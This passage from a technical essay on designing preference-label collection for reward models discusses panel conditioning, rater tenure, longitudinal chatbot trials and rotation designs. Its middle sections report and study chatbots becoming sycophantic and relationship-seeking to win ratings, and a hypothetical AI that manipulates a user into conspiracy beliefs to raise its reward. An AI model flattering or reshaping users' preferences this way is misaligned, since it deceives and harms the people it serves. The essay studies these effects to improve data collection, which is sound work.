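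International comparisons also count against a general effect of repeated interviewing. Krueger and colleagues found no rotation group bias in Canada and a modest, shrinking one in the United Kingdom. If a second interview were enough to change what people say about work, the bias should appear in Canada too.

A developer with a rotating panel of raters could misread the labels in the same way. If the busiest people skip their first round but take part in later ones, first-round labels will differ from fourth-round labels even if the experience of rating doesn't change anyone.

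### Mostly small effects in online panels

Warren and Halpern-Manners argued in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (2012) that social scientists should worry more about conditioning. Several organisations have since tested their own online panels and mostly found small effects or none.

*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Pew Research Center, 2021) tested for conditioning in a heavily surveyed panel. Members who joined in 2014 had taken an average of 58 surveys by late 2020. Pew ran an experiment, compared newer members with longer-standing ones, and checked official voting records from before and after people joined. In the experiment, all members answered questions about their news habits in November 2019. Pew then invited 10,855 of them to six more surveys about news and media, while a random 1,000 received none. In August 2020, both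 groups answered some of the original questions again, and people who had just joined answered them for the first time.

Pew's researchers found no sign that taking part in its survey panel made people follow the news more, discuss politics more, change their party or vote more often. New members became slightly more likely to register to vote. In three of six analyses, members reported less news consumption and political discussion after joining. The researchers think this probably reflects more honest answers, since people may exaggerate these habits at first. That explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked against voting records, which don't cover how much news people follow.

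NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has reported similar results for its AmeriSpeak panel. In *Panel Conditioning*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023) describe a comparison of newer and longer-serving members that found no significant differences in political interest or knowledge. When people took the same survey a year later, they were not noticeably more likely to skip questions, give the same answer to every item in a list or take extreme positions. These comparisons adjusted for demographic characteristics linked to attrition, which is a weaker safeguard than matching people by how long they stay in the panel.

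Bilgen and Dutwin conclude that conditioning isn't even a minor concern in panels that serve many clients, although they advise caution with repeated knowledge questions. People on such panels move from topic to topic and may rarely see the same question twice. The results are therefore less reassuring about raters, who judge chatbot responses in every session.

Pennay and colleagues did find that members of Life in Australia, a national online panel, gave more socially desirable answers over time. They followed 1,333 people who answered the same social survey every July from 2018 to 2021, and chose 13 questions about immigration, inequality and discrimination that people might answer in a way that makes them look good. The average score for socially desirable answers rose from 3.28 to 3.39, on a scale from 1 to about 4.8. Scores rose for 42.5% of people and fell for 22.5%.

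The cause is uncertain because the study had no new members for comparison. Most of the rise came in the final year, whereas a steady effect of time on the panel would have produced a more gradual increase. Australians' views may have changed during the pandemic. The study would also have missed any changes caused by people's first few surveys, because 94% of participants had been on the panel since it began and the 2018 survey was its 18th wave.

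The same data give little evidence that opinions harden. Across 28 questions, the correlation between people's answers in successive years tended to rise on 15 and fall on 13. Only two of the rises and three of the falls were statistically significant.

A German panel provides better evidence that experience can reduce candour. Pennay and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Kraemer and colleagues that compared people answering 23 sensitive questions for the first time with people answering them for the second time. The second-time group left more questions unanswered. In the General Social Survey, by contrast, experienced respondents were less likely to refuse to give their income.

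### A randomised test during the pandemic

In March 2020, Cornesse and colleagues randomly chose 5,598 of 6,397 members of the German Internet Panel to receive weekly surveys about the pandemic for 16 weeks, in addition to the panel's usual survey every two months. Each weekly survey took about ten minutes. The other 799 members stayed on the usual schedule.

The researchers then compared the groups' answers to the regular surveys over the next year and a half.

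| Type of question | Tests | Significant at 5% | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned COVID-19 | 22 | 8 | about 1 |
| Reused from the weekly surveys, with no mention of COVID-19 | 29 | 6 | about 1.5 |
| Unrelated to the weekly surveys | 61 | 7 | about 3 |

Five differences remained after strictly correcting for the number of tests and adjusting for demographic characteristics. Four were about COVID-19 and one was about feelings of depression. People who had answered the weekly surveys felt 0.81 points less personally threatened by the virus on an 11-point scale, but were 0.22 points more concerned about it in general on a four-point scale. One difference appeared more than a year after the weekly surveys ended, so the effects didn't always fade quickly.

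Cornesse and colleagues regard most of the other differences as artifacts of running so many tests. That seems too strong, since chance would produce about six significant results in 112 tests, and they found 21. Three of the 21 came from the same question asked in different months, but that still leaves many more than expected. The correction they used is designed to avoid even one false positive, so it is likely to miss some real effects.

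The main comparison also excluded people who ignored every weekly invitation, but the group without weekly surveys had no such filter, so some differences may reflect who was willing to take part. Everyone had already been invited to at least ten earlier surveys, so the experiment shows how extra surveys affect experienced people and can't tell us how the first few affect beginners.

### Why results differ by type of question

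People who look up the answer to a knowledge question will probably answer it correctly next time. An opinion has no correct answer to learn, so the effect of asking depends more on how firm the opinion already is. Pew's researchers, for instance, expect little change in religious beliefs because those beliefs are so entrenched. People who have never thought about an issue have more room to change, which may be why conditioning often seems strongest early in a panel.

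Asking people about bad behaviour can make them more or less likely to report it later. Cornesse and colleagues describe one experiment in which people became more likely to admit to drunk driving or minor theft after answering questions about them, and another in which people became less likely to report using alcohol, cigarettes or drugs. Greater trust could explain the first result, and embarrassment the second. If both effects occurred in the same panel, some people would become more candid and others less, and the average might not change.

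The time between surveys may also matter. The effect on admissions of drunk driving and theft appeared when the surveys were a month apart but not when they were a year apart, while the effect on reported alcohol and drug use lasted a year.

People don't always learn to avoid follow-up questions, even after a burdensome questionnaire. In another experiment that Cornesse and colleagues describe, people answered up to 49 questions about their friends and contacts, either once or twice within little more than a month. Those who answered twice could have shortened the second survey by naming fewer people, but they didn't.

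Preference comparisons resemble several of these types of question. Comparing two answers about antibiotics is partly a knowledge question, so raters might become more accurate with experience. Judging whether a joke is offensive invites people to give the respectable answer, and they might become more or less candid. Many raters may never have thought about whether a chatbot should open with a compliment, so their preference could change easily. When one response is plainly nonsense, hardly anyone's choice should change.

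### From survey answers to preference labels

No published study appears to have measured panel conditioning directly in preference labels. Such a study would have new and experienced raters judge the same comparisons at the same time, and would account for which raters stay on. The concern therefore depends on how far the survey results apply to rating.

Raters repeat the same kind of task far more than survey respondents do. People in the General Social Survey answered a few hundred questions on many subjects, then waited two years before the next round. The busiest workers in Anthropic's 2022 collection each supplied thousands of labels, all about chatbot responses. In the German experiment, 16 short surveys on one subject were enough to shift some opinions about it.

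Survey interviewers generally try not to reveal which answers they prefer, but companies that employ raters often reveal their preferences deliberately, through guidelines and corrections. Some of the resulting change in raters' answers is training, which is welcome if the raters' job is to apply the company's judgement.

Paying raters for agreement could push further in the same direction. Suppose a rater prefers B but believes 70% of colleagues will pick A, and the company pays a bonus for matching the majority. The rater earns more by picking A. If enough raters reason this way, a 70-30 split can become almost unanimous without anyone changing their mind. Newcomers might take a while to learn what their colleagues choose, so the effect would probably grow with tenure.

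Other features of rating should make conditioning weaker. Survey respondents often have to search their memory or form an opinion on the spot, whereas raters have both responses in front of them. A factual error or a missing step is visible whether the rater is on their first comparison or their thousandth. Raters also reveal less about themselves than people answering questions about income or drug use, so they have less to hide.

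Returning respondents in the General Social Survey answered new questions much as newcomers did, and most comparisons are also new to the rater. This is only partly reassuring, because raters keep answering the same question, which response is better, about texts that may be new but are often written in a familiar style. Conditioning therefore seems more likely to affect how raters judge length, tone and formatting than whether they notice a particular factual error.

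Even a modest effect would matter. If rating responses raised a panel's preference for longer ones from 60% to 65%, about the size of the gaps on the General Social Survey's science questions, the reward model would learn a difference of 0.62 instead of 0.41 between longer and shorter responses. This five-point shift is almost three times the standard error from using only 40 raters.

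## Judgements that change after longer use of a model

Some qualities of a response only show when people act on it or keep using the model, so choosing better raters wouldn't help. A rater who compares two holiday itineraries can see which is clearer, but not that one leaves too little time to change trains. Someone reading a chatbot's compliment can't tell how it will sound after a month of similar compliments.

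Suppose response A looks 0.5 points better than response B on first reading, but people who had followed the advice in both would rate A a full point worse. One-session labels would favour A 62% of the time, whether they came from 40 raters or 12,000. A standing panel has the same problem if its members only see isolated pairs. After six months they have read thousands of responses, but they haven't followed the advice or relied on one model from day to day.

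### Traits that win short conversations

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' responses from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Sycophancy means excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoidance of disagreement. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming to share the user's experiences. The two models trained on PRISM preferences scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking than the models without that training.

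Participants gave higher ratings to responses that were more sycophantic or more relationship-seeking. With response length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on the 100-point scale (95% interval 1.82 to 2.69), and each extra point of relationship-seeking with a rating 1.11 points higher (0.55 to 1.66). The association was larger for specific, tailored content, at 4.88 points.

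Multiplying these figures suggests that the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points and the added relationship-seeking by about 0.7. The trained models led the others by roughly seven points on average, so the two traits would explain about a quarter of that lead. This share may be too high, because the rewards for the traits are adjusted for length but the increases in the traits are not.

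Some of the link may also exist because people who already liked a model drew more flattery from it. When a user became more flattering or agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next response, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. The conversations were short, so the ratings can't show whether people would still enjoy the flattery weeks later.

### Four weeks with the same model

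Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens over a longer period in a randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much relationship-seeking behaviour they showed. To make these versions, the researchers trained a steering vector, a pattern that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used the vector at five strengths, from −1 to +1.

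Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional topics or about UK policy. About 91% of those who started the conversations stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between versions of the model. The table compares versions with positive strength to those with negative strength, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of relationship-seeking models | Change over the month |
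|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | no significant change in the lead |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 | fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | measured only before and after |

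Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. People found the warm models less engaging over time, yet they became sadder when the conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship. The researchers classified 23% of participants as coming to want their model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this group. A month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

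The novelty of the warm models wore off slowly. Their engagement scores fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold models rose by 0.19, so the cold models' gains accounted for slightly more than half of the reduction in the warm models' lead. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this. The warm models were ahead both in the first session and after 20 sessions, but their lead was almost three times as large in the first. Panel conditioning alone can't easily explain why the lead shrank, because both groups answered the same questions equally often.

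The evidence on wanting has weaknesses too. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, just before participants lost access, so it may reflect saying goodbye more than a steadily growing attachment. The result for interest in future companionship is harder to dismiss, because the warm models had no significant effect on it a month later in a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one session.

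### When flattery doesn't wear thin

A three-week experiment had a different result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants assigned an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning.

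Participants consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful and felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, whereas this feeling declined in the trial of relationship-seeking models. One possible reason is that people tire of a machine's claims to have feelings or experiences sooner than they tire of its agreement with their view of a dilemma. The topics also differed, as half of the participants in the earlier trial discussed government policy.

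One-session labels would have predicted these later ratings fairly well. In a separate test, 500 people had a brief conversation with each of the three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But people who used that version for three weeks were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. If it is real, the researchers found it only because they asked about users' lives outside the chatbot. Asking users to rate the chatbot again wouldn't have revealed it, because they still rated it highly.

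### Use can change what people choose

Using a model can also change whether people want to talk to an AI about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for this. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

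The change depended on what people talked about. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among participants assigned to personal topics, but fell slightly, from 20.2% to 19.0%, among those assigned to non-personal topics. The groups differed by 11 points at the start, more than random assignment would usually produce in groups of about 330. The researchers excluded many people who missed surveys or daily conversations, which may have made the groups less alike. They adjusted for people's initial answers, but that may not remove every difference.

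Their shorter experiments provide stronger evidence of cause. The researchers asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had initially preferred a human. However, choosing between an AI and a stranger is quite different from choosing between two chatbot responses, and none of these studies measured how a month of use changes preference labels.

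Following people for longer than a few weeks is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 active users of the companion service Character.AI. Only 439 answered again about a year later, and 108 of them no longer used chatbots. A developer who asked only current users for a later rating would miss people like these, including any who left because they had grown tired of the product.

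### Asking again after a related event

A user may learn within days whether advice worked, but a developer has to know when to ask. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that tries to detect the right moment. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts them to rate the response. It then checks the emails they open in Gmail. If an email concerns the same topic and uses similar words, BITE shows the old conversation and prompts them for a new rating. It also requests permission to share their browsing history from between the two ratings.

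The test for similar words is strict. BITE divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either, and the result must exceed 0.5. Two texts with 90 distinct words each would need more than 60 in common. A short booking confirmation would probably fail this test even if the person had booked the hotel the chatbot recommended.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and collected both ratings for 71 of them, an average of 44 hours apart. Participants rated each quality on a five-point scale.

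| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

On average, people rated the responses lower the second time on all five qualities. Random inconsistency would move ratings in both directions, so the pattern suggests a real change, but eight people are too few to show how common it is. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the five tests. The p-value for clarity, 0.068, seems far too high given that 29 clarity ratings fell and none rose. It would make sense if the test compared participants' averages instead of single ratings, and only four of those averages had changed.

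Interviews suggest why some ratings fell. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. No one could have learned this by rereading the response. But another participant said the repeated surveys had made them warier of the chatbot's praise, so the surveys themselves may have lowered some ratings. To separate the effect of the surveys from the effect of later events, the researchers could have asked for some second ratings at random times, when no related event had occurred.

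Each person in BITE rated only the response they had received, so the ratings are also not preference labels. For many kinds of advice, one person cannot try both responses and compare them later. Someone choosing between two itineraries, for example, can take only one of the trips. A developer could instead randomly assign the two responses to different people and compare the average ratings afterwards. This requires many more people, because differences between them no longer cancel out within each comparison.

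### Why the later rating isn't always better

If a colleague corrects a rater between two ratings, it seems sensible to trust the second, because the rater knew more when giving it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why this reasoning can fail when the AI itself has changed what the rater wants.

Standard methods assume a person has one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to everything the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let this function depend on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI can influence. A developer then has to decide which state of mind they should judge each action by.

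In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them at first and would value each exposure at −100, but one exposure makes him a believer who values later ones at +100. If Bob's view at each moment counts, the total for three exposures is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so converting him is worthwhile. If only his final view counts, the total is positive after one exposure.

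Using only Bob's first view would protect him here, but it can also trap people. If Bob had started as a believer, the AI would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. It can make people miserable too. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is closest to using the final view, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Waiting a month gives the model more time to influence the rater, but it can also expose harm that a quick rating misses. Clickbait, for example, can attract attention at first but later erode users' trust in a site. A longer delay can therefore increase the reward for some kinds of influence and reduce it for others.

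The numbers alone don't show which kind of influence is acceptable. If the AI were offering piano lessons, which a beginner hates and a pianist enjoys, the numbers could be the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would be glad that someone had made them practise. The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose view counts, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals allows the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule only allows the AI to do nothing.

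The repealed policy is an easy case because the new information came from outside the conversation and the person had always wanted accurate advice. The month with a relationship-seeking model is harder. Participants ended it more interested in AI companionship, and we can conclude from the random assignment that the model helped cause this, but not whether the change was good for them. A developer could ask people beforehand whether they would welcome this change, then ask again afterwards. If the answers differ, more ratings won't settle which answer should count.

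## Designs that combine new and returning raters

A developer often wants to know both what people prefer and how their preferences are changing. New raters are better for measuring current preferences, and returning raters are better for measuring change. Survey organisations face the same problem, and many keep part of the sample from one round to the next, which statisticians call partial overlap.

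### How overlap affects the error

Suppose n raters take part in each of two rounds, and a share P of them take part in both. In each round, the developer calculates how often each rater picks the longer response. Let V be the variance of these individual rates, and ρ the correlation between the same person's rates in the two rounds. Then

variance of the change between rounds = (2V/n) × (1 − Pρ)

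variance of the average over both rounds = (V/2n) × (1 + Pρ)

A returning rater who likes long answers raises the overall rate in both rounds. Subtracting one round's rate from the other's removes the effect of this preference, but averaging the two rates does not.

The correlation ρ depends on how many labels each rater gives, because a rate based on more labels is less noisy. In the earlier length example, individual rates had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With that spread, and if tastes stay the same, ρ is 0.05 with one label per rater per round and about 0.6 with 30. The table uses ρ = 0.6 and assumes 400 raters who each give 30 labels per round.

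| Share of raters kept (P) | Variance of the change | Its standard error | Variance of the average | Its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × V/n | 0.99 points | 0.50 × V/n | 0.49 points |
| 0.5 | 1.4 × V/n | 0.83 points | 0.65 × V/n | 0.56 points |
| 1 | 0.8 × V/n | 0.63 points | 0.80 × V/n | 0.63 points |

Compared with drawing new raters each round, keeping everyone cuts the variance of the estimated change by 60% and raises the variance of the average across rounds by 60%. In a handbook on household surveys, the UN Statistics Division recommends keeping the whole sample if there are only two rounds. For three or more, it suggests replacing half each time, because people become more reluctant to answer and their answers may get worse.

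Kolenikov and Angeles (2006), in *On Reuse of Clusters in Repeated Studies*, calculate when returning respondents are worth their cost for measuring change. With ρ = 0.6, they are the better choice unless following one person through both rounds costs more than 2.5 times as much as questioning two different people once each. If a rater needs ten minutes of instructions once and an hour per session, two sessions take 130 minutes with a returning rater and 140 with two newcomers, so returning raters are much better for measuring change. Fresh raters are better for estimating the average, because returning raters would have to cost less than 63% as much to be the better choice. In this simple calculation, partial overlap is never the best choice for either goal alone, but it makes sense for a developer who has both goals or who worries about the effects of long service on raters.

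Cantwell's *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* describes how to use the returning raters' earlier answers to improve estimates. Suppose a panel picks the longer response 60% of the time in the first round, and the half that will stay picks it 62% of the time. In the second round, this half picks it 63% of the time and the newcomers 60%, for an average of 61.5%. But the returning raters already favored length more in the first round and have moved by only one point. Adding that point to the first-round average gives 61%. A composite estimate is a weighted average of these two second-round estimates. With half the raters returning and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between a rater's answers in the two rounds, it can reduce the variance of the current level by 19% and the variance of the change by 32%. With ρ = 0.6, the reductions are 10% and 16%.

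Composite estimates are riskier if rating itself changes people. If a month of rating caused the one-point rise, the 61% estimate would include all of it, while the simple average would include only half.

### Rotation schedules and refreshment samples

The US survey behind the official unemployment rate combines new and returning respondents. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, each household answers for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more. This schedule keeps 75% of the sample from one month to the next and 50% from the same month a year earlier, without interviewing anyone for 16 months in a row.

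Other countries use schedules that suit different comparisons. Canada interviews each household for six consecutive months, so five-sixths of the sample carries over each month, but nobody remains a year later. The United Kingdom interviews people five times at three-month intervals, so samples from consecutive months have no people in common, while samples three months apart share 80%.

Steel and Smith (2005), in *Communicating Variances for Interpretation of Changes and Turning Points in Repeated Surveys*, compare these last two schedules for a survey of 60,000 British households. For a one-month change in unemployment, the standard error is 28,000 people under the Canadian schedule and 42,000 under the British one. The British schedule is slightly better for a three-month change (33,000 against 36,000). It is clearly better for comparing the average of one quarter with the next (19,000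 against 24,000), because each quarterly average comes from three separate sets of people.

Steel and Smith also consider a case where unemployment has been rising by 30,000 a month and then starts to fall at the same rate. After one month, the chance of detecting a statistically significant fall is 26% with the Canadian schedule and 18% with the British one. After three months, the chances are 80% and 87%. A developer who compares models every quarter would therefore gain little by recalling the same raters every month.

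Many opinion panels set no date for members to leave. Their organizers add a refreshment sample, a new random sample that joins in a later round. This replaces people who have left and brings in groups that didn't exist when the panel began, such as new users of a product. The new sample also helps organizers explain why the panel's answers have changed.

Suppose a panel picks the longer response 60% of the time when it starts. A year later, the remaining members pick it 70% of the time, and a refreshment sample of new recruits picks it 62% of the time. The remaining members already picked it 66% of the time when they joined, so dropout accounts for six points of the ten-point rise. The refreshment sample suggests that the wider population moved by two points. The last two points would then be the effect of taking part. This calculation assumes that the new recruits resemble the original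 ones, and that the remaining members would have moved by the same two points as the wider population if they had not taken part.

### A collection plan for preference labels

The organizers should first recruit everyone with the same offer, then decide at random who serves for one session, who serves for several rounds and when each person starts. If one-session raters answered an advertisement for 20 minutes' work and panel members answered one for three months' work, the two groups might differ before anyone rated anything. Random start dates also make each intake similar to the one before, though some people will lose interest while they wait to start.

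Next, the organizers assign comparisons to raters at random and randomize which side each response appears on. They also need to avoid isolated groups of raters. In the English-Chinese data from Riley and colleagues, three translators judged half of the documents and a different group judged the rest. If one group's scores were lower, its members might have been stricter or its documents harder to translate. In the English-German data, each translator worked on three of seven sets of documents, so the sets had raters in common. Adjusting raters' scores afterwards only partly solved the problem, and it helped most in studies that didn't follow the researchers' other recommendations.

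Every rater, including those who take part only once, should give at least two labels under one identifier. New members should join the panel in every round, so that raters who have been on it for different lengths of time judge the same models at the same time.

Some comparisons serve as anchor items. The organizers save both responses from the first round and show them unchanged in later rounds, with the same instructions and layout. The anchors should include both easy and close choices, and pairs of both equal and different length. Each rater sees a given anchor only once, so familiarity with the item doesn't affect the result.

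The organizers pick hidden repeats at random from the rater's sessions at least a month earlier, including comparisons the rater found close. They swap the side on which each option appears. Raters shouldn't see their previous answer. The survey statistician Kalton warns, in a keynote printed in Statistics Canada's *Design and Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (1993), that reminding people of earlier answers can make them too consistent.

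For each label, the organizers record the date, the version of the instructions, the item's position in the session and how many labels the rater has completed. A record of the rater's recent topics would also help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that existing datasets don't reliably include rater identifiers and usually have no record of what raters have been exposed to.

Before training, the organizers set aside some raters at random and keep all their labels for testing.

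### A model that uses these features

The developer can analyse the labels with an extended Bradley-Terry formula. For rater i, comparison j and round k, where the rater has already completed h rounds,

P(A over B) = σ(λₕ × [Δⱼ + (aᵢ + sᵢₖ + cₕ + bₖ) × xⱼ + uᵢⱼ])

- Δⱼ is the difference between the two responses' scores, r(A) − r(B), for a typical newcomer in the first round.
- xⱼ is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words.
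- aᵢ is the rater's lasting taste for length, compared with the average rater's.
- sᵢₖ is a temporary change in that taste during one session, such as impatience.
- cₕ is the average change in taste after h rounds of rating.
- bₖ is a change in taste that affects everyone in round k, whatever their tenure.
- uᵢⱼ is the rater's reaction to this particular comparison.
- λₕ is the precision of raters after h rounds, with newcomers set at 1.

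Suppose Δ is 0.5 and A is 100 words longer, so x = 1. A newcomer with a = −0.3 and no other effects picks A with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. After two rounds, this person's precision has risen to 1.2 and rating has lowered their taste for length by 0.4, so they now pick A with probability σ(1.2 × −0.2), or 44%. An ordinary reward model would treat both choices as evidence about the same score difference.

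Other tastes, such as a liking for bullet points, need their own x, a, s, c and b. The developer can estimate these terms while training the reward model, then use only the reward model's scores to train the language model. Whether to add c back depends on whether the developer wants the judgement of newcomers or veterans.

Without the right data, some of these terms can't be told apart.

| Design feature | What it helps to estimate | What the developer can't separate without it |
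|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of comparisons | Score difference, Δ | Better responses and more favourable raters |
| Two or more linked labels per person | Spread of tastes in a session, a + s | Differences between people and random choices |
| Several sessions per person | Lasting taste, a | A lasting taste and a passing mood |
| Hidden repeats | Reaction to one comparison, u | A personal reaction and a random choice |
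| Newcomers and veterans in the same round, with recorded tenure | Effects of tenure, c and λ | Experience and events that affected everyone |
| Anchor items | Change in everyone's taste, b | Changes in raters and changes in the responses |

Test raters don't make any of these terms estimable. They show whether the resulting scores predict the choices of people outside the training data.

Some problems remain even with every feature in place. When raters answer a hidden repeat from memory, the matching answer looks like a personal reaction, so u will seem larger than it is. If people who like long answers stay longer, c will include their taste unless the developer compares their later labels with their own first-round labels. Precision and taste are hard to separate if the two responses in every comparison differ in length by about the same amount.

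Three rounds help distinguish noise from real change. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, note that asking a question at least three times lets researchers estimate how reliable the answers are. Suppose raters' rates correlate at 0.6 between neighbouring rounds and 0.45 between the first and third. Noise alone would make the two correlations equal, so the drop suggests that tastes changed. If they changed at a steady pace, the reliability of one round's rates is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8, and true tastes correlate at 0.75 from one round to the next.

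A developer who skips the reward model can't easily use all this information. Shirali and colleagues prove that when every type of user labels every comparison, any loss function that reliably leads to the best average reward must ignore the comparisons on which the types disagree. Using those comparisons requires individual reward models, which take more compute to train and more space to store.

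### Spending the 12,000 labels

The developer with 12,000 labels could collect them in four monthly rounds of 3,000. In each round, 60 panel members give 30 labels each and 300 one-session raters give four each.

The panel begins with 60 people. Twenty of them, chosen at random, leave after one round, 20 after two and 20 after three. Twenty newcomers join in each later round and stay for up to three rounds. In the third and fourth rounds, the panel therefore has 20 people in their first round, 20 in their second and 20 in their third. In total, 120 people serve on the panel and another 1,200 serve for one session.

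| Use of the labels | Panel | One-session raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons for training | 5,280 | 3,000 | 8,280 |
| Anchor items | 1,440 | 1,000 | 2,440 |
| Hidden repeats | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Testing on unseen raters | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 7,200 | 4,800 | 12,000 |

Panel members judge six anchors per session from a bank of 30, so nobody runs out of unseen anchors in three rounds. Returning members also judge four hidden repeats from their first session, which took place one or two months earlier. Of the one-session raters, 1,000 each judge three new comparisons and one anchor, and the other 200 are the test raters.

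If all the mixed design's labels concerned length and counted equally, they would provide as much information about the average as roughly 3,800 independent labels. Giving less weight to each label from the busiest raters would raise this to about 5,900. The equivalent figure was about 752 for the standing panel's 12,000 labels and about 10,900 for the labels from 4,000 people. With the weighting, the mixed design therefore provides roughly half as much information about the average as a large fresh sample, but it also provides information about change.

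This design would measure some changes more precisely than others. Comparing returning members with one-session raters in the same rounds would estimate the effect of tenure on the preference for length with a standard error of about 1.7 points, usually enough to detect a five-point shift but not a two-point one. The 480 repeats from 80 people would measure retest agreement to within about two points, compared with more than five for the 75 repeats in the memory study. The 800 test labels would measure the reward model's accuracy with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is too large to confirm a loss as small as the 2.8 points in OpenAI's test.

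The plan is weakest at measuring changes that affect everyone. In each of the last three rounds, first-time raters supply about 370 anchor labels, so the estimated change in their taste between two of those rounds has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A developer who cares most about such changes would benefit from more anchors. These are best-case figures, because in practice only some comparisons would compare a long response with a short one.

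### What the design costs

Almost a third of the budget goes to anchors, repeats and testing. The developer can also train on the anchors and repeats, but 2,440 labels on 30 anchors improve a reward model much less than 2,440 labels on different comparisons. A developer who needs only a single snapshot of people's preferences would do better to skip the panel and collect a few linked labels from each of several thousand fresh raters.

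Instructing 1,320 people for ten minutes each takes 220 hours, on top of 400 hours of judging. Instructing the 40-person panel took less than seven hours. Changing the instructions halfway through would take more time and could look like a change in all the raters' tastes. If a change is unavoidable, the organizers can give the new instructions to a random half of the raters first and measure the difference between the two halves.

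The plan also assumes that nobody drops out early. It needs 40 people to complete three rounds, but only a third of attentive participants in the kidney study completed three or more sessions. At that rate, the organizers would have to recruit 120 people. Shorter sessions might help, since *Response Burden and Panel Attrition* reports that consumer panels lose more members when tasks are larger or more numerous. But cutting each session from 30 labels to 15 would lower ρ from about 0.6 to 0.44, making returning raters less useful for measuring change.

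Persistent identifiers create a privacy risk. One choice between two answers about depression reveals little, but 90 linked choices may reveal a person's politics, health worries and religion, especially if the rater also writes the prompts. The organizers can use random codes and store names and payment details separately. A one-session rater's code has to link only four labels. For panel members, the organizers can delete the key that connects codes to names after the last payment, but they would then need another way to keep former members out of future fresh samples. Even without names, the data isn't anonymous if the prompts mention an employer or a rare illness.

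### How close existing datasets come

No public preference dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine staggered entry, anchor items and hidden repeats, though several use parts of this design. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has linked labels and shared prompts, but it wasn't designed to follow raters over several rounds. RobotEQ 3.0 includes 20 hidden repeats per participant, but it doesn't have new and returning raters to compare.

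*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, with 821 judgements from 87 people, shows how even a small retest can be useful. Slight preferences proved unstable, so the researchers tested reward models only on pairs with a strong preference. This made the test cleaner, but it can't show how well the models handle close choices.

PRISM-X came close to having a refreshment sample. If the researchers had also recruited a few hundred first-time participants to compare the same four models, they could have checked whether returning participants still chose like new ones.
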